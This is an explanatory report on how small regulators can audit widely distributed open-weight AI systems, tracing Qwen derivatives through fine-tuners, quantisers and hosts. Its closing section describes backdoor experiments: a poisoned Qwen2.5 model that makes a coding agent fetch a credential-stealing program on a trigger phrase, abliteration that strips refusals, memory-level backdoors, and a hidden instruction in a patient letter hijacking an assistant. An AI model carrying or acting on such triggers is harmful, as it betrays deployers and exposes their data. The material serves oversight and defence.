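# Security oversight of widely distributed AI systems in countries with limited audit capacity

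## What an audit of an AI system requires and how far a small regulator can get

In security oversight of AI, a state checks whether the AI systems used on its territory are what their suppliers claim, whether outsiders can tamper with them or use them for attacks, and what happens to the data people type into them. When one company builds and runs a service, the regulator at least knows whom to ask. But many systems are now built on a model that anyone can download, alter and pass on, and its developer may never learn that a hospital on another continent depends on it. A government with few specialists and little computing power has to decide which of these systems to examine, and how closely.

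A model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and a design that determines how to apply them to an input. People use a system, which consists of the model plus its operator's standing instructions, input and output filters, the databases it searches, and its tools and permissions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, gives examples of small changes that can make a system riskier while the model stays the same, such as switching on a new tool or relaxing a filter. A good test result for a model therefore does not carry over to a clinic's chatbot built on it. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026), a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls tests of whole systems essential in developing countries because local applications there are often built on open models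 from elsewhere. Tests of the model alone are still more common.

A closed model stays with its developer, and others use it through an online service, usually a programming interface (API) that charges by the amount of text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, but usually not the training data. A fully open-source model also comes with the training code and either the training data or enough detail about it for a skilled team to build something close to the original, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Press reports often call open-weight models "open source", but the difference matters to an auditor. Someone who has only the weights can run the model a million times and still miss a behaviour that appears only in response to one signal nobody thought to try. With the training data, that person could also search the data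 for signs of the behaviour.

Open weights give a small regulator one large advantage because it can test the model without asking anyone's permission. Dias makes this point and adds that such models let governments and small firms build their own applications at lower cost. But anyone else can alter the weights too, and she lists harmful data introduced in further training and new kinds of failure among the added risks.

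### From the developer to the clinic

In a hypothetical case, a developer in country A trains a base model and uploads the weights to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people share models. A two-person firm in country B downloads the weights and fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on medical questions in a regional language. It then quantises the model, storing the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and uploads this derivative to the hub under a new name. A hosting company in country C loads the derivative on its servers and rents out access. A software house in country D connects the hosted model to a database of patient records, writes the standing instructions and sells the package to the health ministry, which puts it into 300 clinics.

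The firm in country B and the host are intermediaries, the software house is the integrator, and the ministry is the deployer. This is an ordinary arrangement, but none of them has full information about the system. The ministry has a contract with the integrator and probably with no one further up the supply chain. The regulator in country D has clear legal power over only the ministry and the integrator, although the changes most likely to have damaged the model took place in country B.

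The host deserves more attention than it usually gets, since every question and answer passes through its machines. According to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, earlier research proposed that data-centre operators keep records for governments, verify what AI companies say about their use of computing power, and help enforce rules. That would suit country C well, but country D would have to ask country C for help. Concern about such dependence is one reason governments, including India's, want data centres at home.

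### Four questions

To check that a file is what its supplier claims, a technician can compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and compare it with the value the developer published. This takes ordinary IT skills and very little time, but the technician needs the file, which the host holds, and the check works only on an unaltered copy. Once the firm in country B has fine-tuned and quantised the model, the hash will differ, and the regulator then needs provenance, a record of where the file came from and who changed what. Even a perfect match proves only that the file is the developer's own, and that file may be flawed. With a closed model there is no file to check. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors develop statistical signatures of a model to confirm that customers get the model the auditors tested, but as part of an audit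 that lasts months.

An audit should test whether outsiders can subvert the system. Suppose a patient's uploaded letter contains a hidden line telling the assistant to send the last fifty records to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the attacker has carried out agent hijacking, which means diverting an AI agent from its task through instructions planted in material it reads. To test for this, auditors need the running system, or a copy with the same tools and permissions and made-up patients. They also need professional skill in breaking into computer networks, and someone who can write the attacks in the languages the clinics use. The model's weights alone would be of limited help, because the weakness may be in the link to the database. A regulator in country D can order the ministry and the integrator to provide this access, so its legal footing is firmer for this part of the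 audit than for any other.

An audit can test whether the model would give real help to someone trying to attack others, for example by writing malicious software or planning a poisoning. Developers add safeguards that make a model refuse such requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, so a serious test measures what the model can do without them. Testers need the weights or privileged access from the developer, powerful hardware, and specialists in the kind of attack being tested. Few small regulators could staff this, but they may not need to, because the base model has the same abilities in every country. A good test by one capable institute could serve many governments, though fine-tuned derivatives are a harder case.

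An audit also has to ask where the data go. Model weights are just numbers, so it is the software around them that sends data anywhere. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own server can keep its patients' questions in the building, but if it uses the same model through the developer's online service, every question goes to the developer. The answer therefore depends far more on the host and the integrator than on the model. Network engineers can monitor the traffic leaving the hospital and lawyers can read the contracts, which is usually enough to establish where the data arrive first. To learn what the host in country C does with the data afterwards, country D needs the host's own records, which the host may not hand over.

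### Evaluation, audit, certification, self-declaration

A regulator can accept very different amounts of evidence on each question. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves under set conditions. An audit is a structured, independent examination of a particular system, with documented findings. It often includes evaluations and what Brundage and colleagues call verification, which is checking one specific claim, such as the amount of computing power a company says it used in training. Certification is an organization's formal statement that a product or professional meets defined requirements. Dias notes that someone must then accredit that organization, which means assessing whether it is competent to judge. In a self-declaration, the supplier states that its system meets the rules and the regulator does not check. This costs the state almost nothing, but its value depends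 heavily on what happens to suppliers who lie.

How long an audit takes depends on the level of assurance it aims for. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels, based on how far an outsider can trust the conclusion. At the lowest, the only one they considered achievable at the time of writing, auditors examine one system for a few weeks to a few months. They get API access to several versions of the model, can switch the safety filters on and off, run their own private tests, read some internal documents and interview key staff. The next level takes months at least and includes logs, incident records and interviews across the company. The top two levels, at which auditors could begin to rule out deliberate deception, are not yet feasible for anyone.

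These durations fit a small regulator's work only loosely, because Brundage and colleagues write about the developers of the most advanced closed models and leave aside both open-weight models and firms that deploy what others have built. An auditor in country D could download the weights without negotiating for them, but would not get the developer's logs or access to its staff that way. Brundage and colleagues also remark briefly that an audit of a firm that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model as well, which is a difficulty for every country that relies on models developed elsewhere.

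Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks", because companies keep changing the model, the software around it and the settings. They want audit reports to state the conditions under which the findings hold and to lapse when those conditions change. For the clinics in country D, somebody therefore has to tell the regulator when the integrator switches to a new derivative.

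### What regulators have to work with

According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), a government can put an AI policy into practice only if it has staff who can buy and test a system before use, people who monitor it afterwards and decide when to change or retire it, suitable technical infrastructure, and funding that lasts beyond the launch of the strategy. Dias gives the fullest account of how much of this exists in developing countries. She drew on desk research, consultations with a working group of assurance specialists, and interviews with 20 practitioners in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. That sample is too small to represent those regions, and her figures come mostly from other publications, some more reliable than others.

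Dias compares initial allocations for AI trust and safety of roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil with $82 million for the United States' AI safety institute, $65 million for the United Kingdom's, $51 million for the European Union's and $36.5 million for Canada's in 2025. The gap is surely real, but its size is uncertain, and the figures are not comparable enough to calculate ratios. Her source for the American figure is a budget request to Congress. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis by a Washington think tank that she also cites, gives the British figure as an annual budget and the Canadian one as a pledge with no stated period.

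Computing power is scarcer still. Dias reports that only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI models, and that about 75% of the world's clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most of this work, are in the United States. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) count about 260 data centres of any kind in all of Africa and more than 4,438 in the United States. They also quote another count that puts the US figure above 5,400. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a census of GPUs in public clouds has led to a division of the world into a "Compute North" equipped to develop AI, a "Compute South" equipped mainly to run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. The Compute South is better placed to audit AI than this description suggests, since most testing consists of running a finished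 model.

A regulator without its own chips can rent them. Dias cites December 2025 price estimates ranging from about $500 a month for the weakest GPU option on Google's cloud to $64,000 for the strongest. At the higher price, India's $2 million would last 31 months if none of it went to salaries. She says evaluating a medium or large model takes at least four to eight GPUs with 40 to 80 gigabytes of memory each, and very large models may need dozens. For the smaller figure she cites MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks for how fast hardware trains models, so it is a rough guide to what a security test needs.

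Her example of what testing costs is HELM, a Stanford project that measured 30 language models on seven qualities, including accuracy, bias and toxicity, in 42 scenarios. The researchers paid $38,001 for access to the closed models and used about 19,500 GPU-hours on the open ones. Those figures come from a 2022 paper, revised in 2023. Prabhakar and colleagues quote an estimate that the price of querying a model of a given ability fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, so repeating the same test would now cost far less. However, testing an agent that works through a long task with several tools uses much more computing than asking a short question, and much of the security worry is now about agents. The HELM figures are best read as evidence that broad testing costs a significant amount of money, not as a guide to current prices.

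A shortage of skilled people may be the tighter limit. A technical evaluation needs people who know machine learning, programming and statistics. An audit against legal rules needs lawyers, and one in a hospital needs clinicians. Dias reports that training is expensive, courses are few, and trained people leave for better pay abroad. One of her interviewees said that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to take on AI. Local languages add work that a regulator in an English-speaking country does not face. To adapt one English bias test for India, researchers had to review its question templates by hand, have people check that they made sense in an Indian setting, translate them into seven languages, have translators check the results, and design new measures, all before the first experiment.

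Laws at home and abroad can obstruct an audit. Auditors need data from local people to test a system properly, but many developing countries have strict data-protection laws that limit sending personal data across borders. Dias describes a Kenyan research organisation, AICE Africa, that resorted to combining federated learning, a method in which the data stay on local devices, with blockchain cryptography to comply with the law. This was expensive, and in her view plain anonymisation would have protected people equally well for a fraction of the cost. The American Electronic Communications Privacy Act also stops companies from giving foreign authorities the content of personal communications unless the two countries have a suitable treaty or agreement. If the host in country C were an American company, the Act might prevent it from giving stored conversations to the regulator in country D.

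Fear of retaliation is another constraint. When the European Union placed obligations on foreign AI companies, the response included threats of tariffs. Dias reasons that a developing country with similar rules could expect similar treatment and would be far less able to withstand it, particularly if it depends on foreign aid. She infers this from Europe's experience and names no developing country that this has happened to. The argument may still hold, because a government that expects a tariff can drop a rule before anyone threatens one.

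### Eight auditors and 240 systems

Suppose, again as an invented example, that the regulator in country D employs eight auditors, who each work 42 weeks a year after leave and training, or 336 person-weeks in total. If an audit takes six person-weeks, the office can complete 56 a year. Suppose also that 240 AI systems in the country are important enough to audit, and that each changes four times a year through a new model, tool or filter. That makes 960 versions a year, and the office can audit just under 6% of them. It would need 138 auditors to audit them all.

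Six person-weeks per audit is an optimistic assumption, given the durations that Brundage and colleagues expect even at their lowest level. If each audit takes twelve person-weeks, the office completes 28 audits and coverage drops to about 3%.

The obvious remedy is to examine only the riskiest systems. How much that helps depends on how the office spends the same 336 weeks:

| What the office examines | Systems reached | What it achieves |
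|---|---|---|
| Any of the 960 versions, unranked | at most 56 of 240 | 6% of all versions |
| The riskiest 56 systems, once a year each | 56 | one version in four of each |
| The riskiest 24 systems, every version where possible | 24 | 58% of their 96 versions |
| The riskiest 14 systems, every version | 14 | all 56 of their versions |
| The riskiest 37 systems: one full audit each, then a one-week review of each later change | 37 | some examination of all 148 of their versions |

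The last row looks like the most efficient option, but a reviewer can deal with a change in one week only if somebody reports the change and describes it accurately. Without that record, the reviewer has to start over, which takes six weeks.

Ranking also has drawbacks. The office needs a list of the 240 systems, which few governments have, and must judge each one by how many people it affects, what it has permission to do and how sensitive its data are. If one of the eight auditors spends all their time on this, the other seven complete 49 audits. Whichever row the office picks, around 200 systems go unexamined, and it will have ranked some of them wrongly. A derivative with a hidden flaw may be running in twenty modest systems, none of which would rank among the riskiest. For the question about the file, the office would do better to count by model than by system, because one check of a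 shared file covers every system that runs it.

Not every poor country is in country D's position, and rich countries have its problem too. Cai and Guan object to treating developing countries as one group, and contrast India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates with Fiji and the Caribbean states, which lean heavily on regulatory templates from UNESCO or regional bodies. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that even the European Union's AI Act, with its binding duties, needs adequate institutional capacity to work. According to CSIS, the better-established national AI safety institutes had about 20 to 30 staff each in late 2024, and most members of their international network had annual budgets near $10 million. If 20 to 30 people replaced the eight auditors and did only audits, they would complete 140 to 210 a year, or 15% to 22% of the 960 versions.

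## How one model family, Qwen, reaches users through many hands

Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The smallest can run on a phone, and the largest need a server full of specialised chips. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Qwen was the most downloaded family of open language models by early 2026, and that developers were building more new derivatives on it than on all other families together. A person who uses one of these derivatives may not know that it began as Qwen.

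### From Alibaba to the deployer

Alibaba releases a Qwen model by uploading the weights to a hub with a licence and a model card (a page of documentation). Most Qwen models carry Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, alter and pass on the files. Alibaba also has a usage policy on its website, but Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found that neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. They argue that the policy would probably not bind anyone even if they did, because the rights Apache 2.0 grants are too broad to allow limits on use. A firm can therefore comply with the licence without ever seeing the policy.

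After the release, other people take over:

| Step | Who acts | What may change | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Alibaba | Nothing yet | The original file and its hash, the card, the licence |
| Fine-tuning | A company, a university or one person at home | Knowledge, languages, tone, refusals | A new file, plus the name of the parent model and a note on the training data if the uploader adds them |
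| Quantisation | Often a volunteer group | Accuracy, and possibly the safeguards | Usually the precision, in the file name; the exact settings less reliably |
| Repackaging | Volunteer groups and makers of software for running models | File format, default instructions and settings | A link to the earlier version, if the uploader keeps it |
| Hosting | A company that rents out access | Which version runs, what filters surround it, what the host stores | The host's own logs and its contract |
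| Deployment | A ministry, bank or hospital | Standing instructions, databases, tools, permissions | Purchase documents and the system's configuration |

One person may do several of these jobs, and a deployer with skilled staff can download Qwen from Alibaba's page without using the intermediaries in the middle of the table.

The main public record of a derivative's ancestry is a Hugging Face tag that names the parent model, but this tag is often missing or incomplete. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's download history, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) paid trained annotators to work out by hand which models the most popular ones descended from, along with other details that the site's data often lacked.

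Some derivatives are adapters, small files of extra weights loaded on top of an unaltered model. If an auditor checked only the main model file, its hash would match Alibaba's, but the system might behave quite differently from Qwen, so the auditor also has to ask what else the host loads.

### What the download counts measure

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 of the main open language models released since ChatGPT. Hugging Face gave them monthly download figures for six leading developers from November 2023 to early July 2025, and since then they have recorded the total downloads of every public model each day. They removed unusual spikes from the older data. They count a model as a derivative if its tag names one of the tracked models as its parent and it has more than five downloads.

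On this count, Qwen had reached 942.1 million downloads by March 2026, nearly twice the 476 million of Llama, the model family from the American company Meta. Qwen overtook Llama only in September 2025. Its share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, but the monthly shares are noisy. Lambert and Brand attribute one jump in 2024 mostly to spam, and they describe Qwen's share since May 2025 as 40% or more and growing slowly. The latest figure of 69% may therefore not be a settled share.

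The derivative count leaves out copies in GGUF and MLX, two formats for running models on ordinary computers. This is reasonable for a study of who builds on Qwen, since such copies add little new. But a regulator has to consider them too, because they are often the files people run.

About three quarters of the downloads went to small models, those with fewer than 10 billion weights. In February 2026 six small Qwen models, each with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, were downloaded 32.9 million times, about as many as all the models of six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and France's Mistral. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight. At four bits per weight it takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. A government that watched only its data centres would miss such a model. But a regulator can test it on one graphics card,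 at far lower cost than the large-model evaluations that Dias priced.

*The ATOM Report* gives two different totals for all tracked downloads up to March 2026. The total is over 3 billion in its description of the method, but 2.04 billion in its comparison of regions (1.15 billion for Chinese models, 723 million for American ones and 163 million for European ones). Lambert and Brand do not explain the difference of almost a billion. Models from other regions seem unlikely to account for so much, and the removal of spikes may explain part of it, but that is a guess. Qwen's 942.1 million downloads would be 46% of the smaller total and at most 31% of the larger one. Qwen's lead over Llama does not depend on either total, so the ranking is more reliable than any statement about Qwen's share.

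A download in these figures is any request for a model's files, including automatic requests from software, so download counts do not measure how many people use a model. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, which downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers' automatic tests run, although hardly anyone uses that model. Downloads can also understate use, since a company may download Qwen once, copy it to a hundred servers and answer questions from a million people.

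The counts are even less useful for finding out where a model runs. Lambert and Brand assign each model to a region by its developer's headquarters, so a download of Alibaba's Qwen counts as Chinese wherever the downloader is. Even a log of downloaders' locations would not show where the users are, because a host in one country can serve a ministry in another.

Data from hosting services rank developers differently from download counts. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosted models, measures use in tokens, the word fragments that models process. In January 2026 DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had 31.1% of the open-model tokens there. The phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2% with a model that was released the month before and did not have a comparable number of downloads. Lambert and Brand nevertheless find that the different measures show the same broad trends.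 Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because its range of models and its customers are limited. Download counts and OpenRouter data can both show that Qwen and DeepSeek are important, but a regulator that wants to know how many hospitals in its country run Qwen will have to ask the hospitals.

### More developers and fewer base models

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used its internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models accounted for 97.6% of downloads. They counted 2.2 billion downloads over five years, while Lambert and Brand counted at least 2.04 billion for about 1,500 models in less than half that time. Rapid growth since August 2025 partly explains why the totals are so close, but the stricter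 counting rule probably also matters a good deal.

Companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of people with no declared affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. A new layer of intermediaries also appeared, which mainly convert and compress other people's models. Three of them (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, against 4.6% for Qwen's own account. One of the ten most downloaded models of that year was a repackaged copy of a small Qwen2.5 model, compressed to four bits. These figures include image and speech models, so they do not measure the share of Qwen users who rely on an intermediary's copy, but that share must be considerable.

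Disclosure of training data fell over the same period. Models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and 39.8% in 2025, when models with no disclosure about their data had a larger share for the first time, at 43.1%. Auditors can therefore search the training data of fewer of the models in use. The annotators examined 2,875 popular models, which make up about half of all downloads, so the rest of the hub may look different.

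More people are publishing models, but they increasingly start from the same few. Longpre and colleagues found that concentration on the hub declined for several years and then rose in 2025, as Qwen and DeepSeek together took 14% of downloads of recent models. This figure is not directly comparable with Qwen's 69% of new derivatives, which is a share of new models built on the leading language models rather than of downloads for models of every kind. Both figures suggest concentration around a few Chinese base models.

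Enforcement is harder because development is spread across many people. The last person to alter a file may be a student who has a user name but no company, published address or legal duty to answer a foreign regulator's questions.

Thousands of systems may descend from one popular Qwen model, which makes shared testing of that model more worthwhile. But a weakness in the model may also reach all of them at once. A regulator benefits from shared testing only if deployers can name their base model, and many may have bought a product sold under a different name.

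### The ready-made app

Most people who use a chatbot never handle model weights. DeepSeek publishes its weights, as Alibaba does, but it also offers a free app and website. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that DeepSeek had 89% of the chatbot market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, and that its use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. AP's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) put its market share in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger at 11% to 14%.

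Microsoft's explanation is that the app needs no subscription or credit card, and that DeepSeek and partners such as the phone and network company Huawei promoted it in Africa, partly through telecom services. AP added that in many places with high DeepSeek use, it was the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers. This is only a correlation, and people who buy inexpensive phones might choose a free app anyway. But phone defaults could plausibly bring DeepSeek to millions of users without any decision by a ministry or hospital.

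Microsoft sells AI products that compete with DeepSeek's, and its report describes open-source AI as a possible tool of Chinese influence. Microsoft based the estimates on anonymised data from its own products, then adjusted them for each country's devices, internet access and population. The adjustment must be large in countries where most people go online by phone and few of those phones run Microsoft software, so the African figures are better treated as rough estimates.

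They are also shares of a small market. According to iAfrica's *South Africa Leads Africa in Generative AI Adoption*, Microsoft put generative AI use in early 2026 at 8.7% of working-age people in Kenya and below 8% in Uganda and Ethiopia. If DeepSeek had 14% of those users in Uganda, it would reach at most about 1.1% of working-age Ugandans.

The DeepSeek shares date from late 2025 and may have risen or fallen since. Microsoft's later figures are for AI use as a whole. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that 15.4% of working-age people in the Global South used AI, up from 14.1% in the second half of 2025. The figure rose to 16.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

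For a regulator, an app run by a single company has one clear advantage over a derivative of Qwen, because the regulator can question the company and restrict the service, as several governments have done with DeepSeek. But the company receives every question people type and can change the model overnight. A nurse can paste a patient's notes into the app on her own phone, even if the hospital has never signed a contract. The regulator would also have to find out who operates the assistant on a particular phone, since a phone maker could run DeepSeek's open weights on its own servers.

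### Why rules and model cards miss derivatives

Chae and colleagues point out that the strictest disclosure rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

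A typical derivative falls far below these thresholds. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly one two-millionth of the European threshold. The base model would reach the threshold only if it were trained on about 208 trillion tokens, so the small Qwen models are probably below it as well.

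The compute thresholds suit their main purpose of identifying the few models with the most dangerous abilities while exempting everyone else from the paperwork. However, the harm a bad derivative model can do to a ministry does not depend on how much computation went into it.

The European law also sets duties for less powerful general-purpose models, including giving technical documentation to firms that build on them. But Chae and colleagues note that models under a free and open-source licence are generally exempt from this duty unless they pose systemic risk. A small Qwen model under Apache 2.0 would probably be exempt. Even if it weren't, Alibaba's documentation would describe the file Alibaba released, not the one the ministry runs.

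Many deployers therefore rely mainly on model cards for information. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, 425 stated a licence, 376 had some safety-specific content and 106 had an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with the model. Qwen's cards tended to contain few safety terms, while Meta's and Google's contained more. The more popular models in the sample were no better documented than the rest.

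The share of models with a use policy is low partly because of how Chae and colleagues counted. They counted none of the 96 Qwen models, 19.2% of the sample, as having a policy because the model cards do not mention Alibaba's. Counting all 96 would have raised the share from 21% to 40%. Their choice is defensible, since a policy that nobody sees gives no notice, but the 21% figure does not mean that the developers of the remaining models have no policy.

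A larger weakness is that Chae and colleagues measured safety content by searching for keywords. A card that mentions information security (288 did) might report a careful test or contain a single vague warning, and a card with few keywords might link to a long technical paper. The sample also consists of popular models, whereas a regional-language derivative used in a clinic may have a few hundred downloads. They say that safety documentation becomes separated from models as people alter and re-upload them. This is likely, but they did not measure how often it happens.

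One proposal is a standard card that would state a model's ancestry, where its safety training came from, and how it failed under realistic misuse. The proposal acknowledges that developers may disclose selectively, and suggests that outside audits and checks by the hubs would help. For a country with eight auditors, somebody else would have to do that work, and the proposal doesn't say who would pay for it.

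The claim that model cards contain too little information for oversight is probably right, though the keyword counts are not the best evidence for it. A card is the uploader's own declaration about one file. Even an excellent card cannot describe a filter that a host adds later or a database that a ministry connects to the model. Cards are more useful for simple facts such as the parent model and the licence, which a regulator can read in minutes if it knows which card to check.

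### A ministry chatbot after three intermediaries

Suppose a labour ministry runs a chatbot that answers questions about unemployment benefits in a regional language. A graduate student fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 200,000 conversations in that language and uploaded the result. A volunteer group compressed the student's model to four bits and uploaded it in a format for inexpensive hardware. A hosting company abroad now runs the group's version behind a filter and sells access to it as "CivicChat 8B", and the ministry's contract mentions only that product.

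A newspaper then reports that the chatbot told a user how to forge a payslip. The regulator asks the ministry which model it uses, and the ministry asks the host. The host names the volunteer group's file and supplies a hash, which matches the file on the hub. The match is good evidence that the host has that file, but it does not prove that the host runs it for the ministry.

An auditor can check the volunteers' work by compressing the student's model again and comparing hashes, provided the group recorded its software version and settings. The student's work is harder to check. The student never published the conversations because they contain personal details, and repeating the training would rarely produce an identical file anyway.

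The auditor therefore compares behaviour, and gives the same 500 harmful requests to each version:

| Version | Requests refused or blocked, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-8B | 450 |
| The student's fine-tuned model | 290 |
| The volunteers' compressed copy | 280 |
| CivicChat, with the host's filter | 380 |

Fine-tuning did most of the damage. It made the model refuse 160 fewer requests, perhaps because the student's conversations contained only helpful answers. Compression reduced refusals by another ten. The host's filter caught 100 requests that the compressed model would have answered, but 120 still got through. The regulator now knows that a better filter would help quickly and that a different derivative would help more. It has not ruled out hidden behaviour, which 500 ordinary requests would be unlikely to trigger.

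This test needs little computing, since a model of this size can produce 500 answers within a day on one rented graphics card. Reading the 2,000 answers in a regional language takes longer, about 67 hours at two minutes each, or one and two-thirds person-weeks.

The auditor was also lucky that all three intermediaries left traces to follow. If each intermediary independently had an 80% chance of passing on an adequate record, the ministry would have a complete record in about 51% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the student had deleted the account, the auditor could have compared Alibaba's model with the compressed copy but could not have separated the effect of fine-tuning from that of compression. The contract mentions only a product name, so the host may replace the file next month without telling the ministry.

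## A backdoor hidden in a copy of Qwen2.5

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a rare phrase, a customer's name or a date. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data, which is called data poisoning, or by editing the model's weights directly. Anyone who handled the files for the labour ministry's chatbot could have done either.

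*How abliterated models can get you pwned* (2026) describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-weight Alibaba model that can operate software tools. Abliteration is a cheap alteration that removes a model's ability to refuse requests. Hugging Face has abliterated versions of most popular open-weight models, and the company thinks wanting one is the most common reason people download altered weights without checking them. But an attacker can hide a backdoor just as well in a model altered for a respectable purpose, such as answering medical questions in a regional language.

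### What the altered model did

The researchers trained the model on 625 examples of a coding agent at work, 125 of them poisoned. Training took about two and a half hours on one rented graphics card and cost about $8. The whole project, including earlier work on a smaller model, cost less than $50. They then connected the altered model to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which can read files and run commands on a programmer's computer.

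The model directed the agent to download and run the researchers' program in all 50 requests that contained the trigger phrase. It chose the right action in all 50 requests without the phrase. In a recorded demonstration, the program sent the project's credentials (passwords and keys for other services) to an outside server.

The altered weights held only the program's address. Whoever controls that address can later replace the program without changing the model, so a ministry could inspect its system in March and still lose its data to a program written in June.

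A score of 50 out of 50 does not rule out occasional errors on normal requests, since a model that mishandled 5% of them would still get all 50 right about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). In the smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on normal requests also stayed high, at 99% to 100% across three training runs. Yet 15 poisoned examples among 1,500 were enough for the trigger to work in 75% to 98% of attempts. A buyer who compared benchmark scores would have seen almost no difference.

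The test has limits that matter to a regulator. ProjectDiscovery put nothing between the model and the agent, so the results show what happens in an unprotected system. A coding agent with permission to run commands is also close to ideal for an attacker, and a chatbot with no tools could not have downloaded anything. The researchers supplied the trigger themselves, but a real attacker would have to choose a phrase that turns up in normal use or plant one in material the model reads, as in agent hijacking. The researchers also created the backdoor, so the experiment is not evidence that Alibaba's original file contains one, and it does not estimate how many altered models on the hub do.

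### How few poisoned examples it takes

Other researchers have reached similar results with different models. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned a model with only ten examples, in about an hour and for less than $100. The altered model wrote code with a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on the machine running it. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how Mada planted backdoors in five open-weight models with different designs. Several of these researchers work for companies that sell security products and gain from alarm about the subject. But the experiments are cheap enough for others to repeat, and with so many independent successes, the basic result is unlikely to be wrong.

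In these cases, the attacker altered a finished model, but attackers can also plant a backdoor by poisoning the documents a model is trained on. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for data science and AI, published work on how few poisoned documents this takes. *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that 250 were enough for a model with 13 billion weights. ProjectDiscovery cites the finding that the number stays roughly constant as models grow.

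This finding matters because it means that large models aren't protected by having more training data. If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data, a larger training set would require more poisoned documents, but the number needed is fixed. In a training set of a billion documents, 250 would be 0.000025% of the total. If a developer collects text from the public internet, an outsider might get poisoned pages into the collection, and the developer could then publish a backdoored model in good faith.

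The figure of 250 counts documents that reached the training data. A regulator cannot infer from it how many pages an attacker would have to publish for 250 to survive the developer's filters, or whether so few could teach a model something as elaborate as stealing credentials. ProjectDiscovery needed 20% poisoned examples for its larger model instead of 1%, and attributes the increase to the harder task, which had eleven tools and longer instructions.

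An attacker can also edit a model's stored memory. Some newer models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, have a built-in memory that they use to recall what they learned. Pillar Security, a company that specialises in AI, and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor in this kind of memory, in an attack they named BadEngram. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the researchers changed about 0.02% of the model's weights in one controlled experiment. In a separate test, they confined a backdoor to the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

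### Why a model can pass every test

Suppose a random test has probability p of containing the trigger. One test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million and an auditor runs 100,000 tests, the chance of missing the trigger every time is 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, the auditor would need about three million tests. At one second per test, these would take one machine about 35 days.

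One in a million is also a high estimate of the auditor's chance of finding the trigger in each test. If the trigger is two particular words in a row and the auditor draws pairs at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each pair has one chance in 2.5 billion of being right. An auditor who ran 100,000 tests would then have a 99.996% chance of missing the trigger.

The tests provide very little information. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of derivatives like the ministry's have a backdoor that one test in a million would trigger. After 100,000 clean tests, the probability that this derivative has one falls from 1% to about 0.91%.

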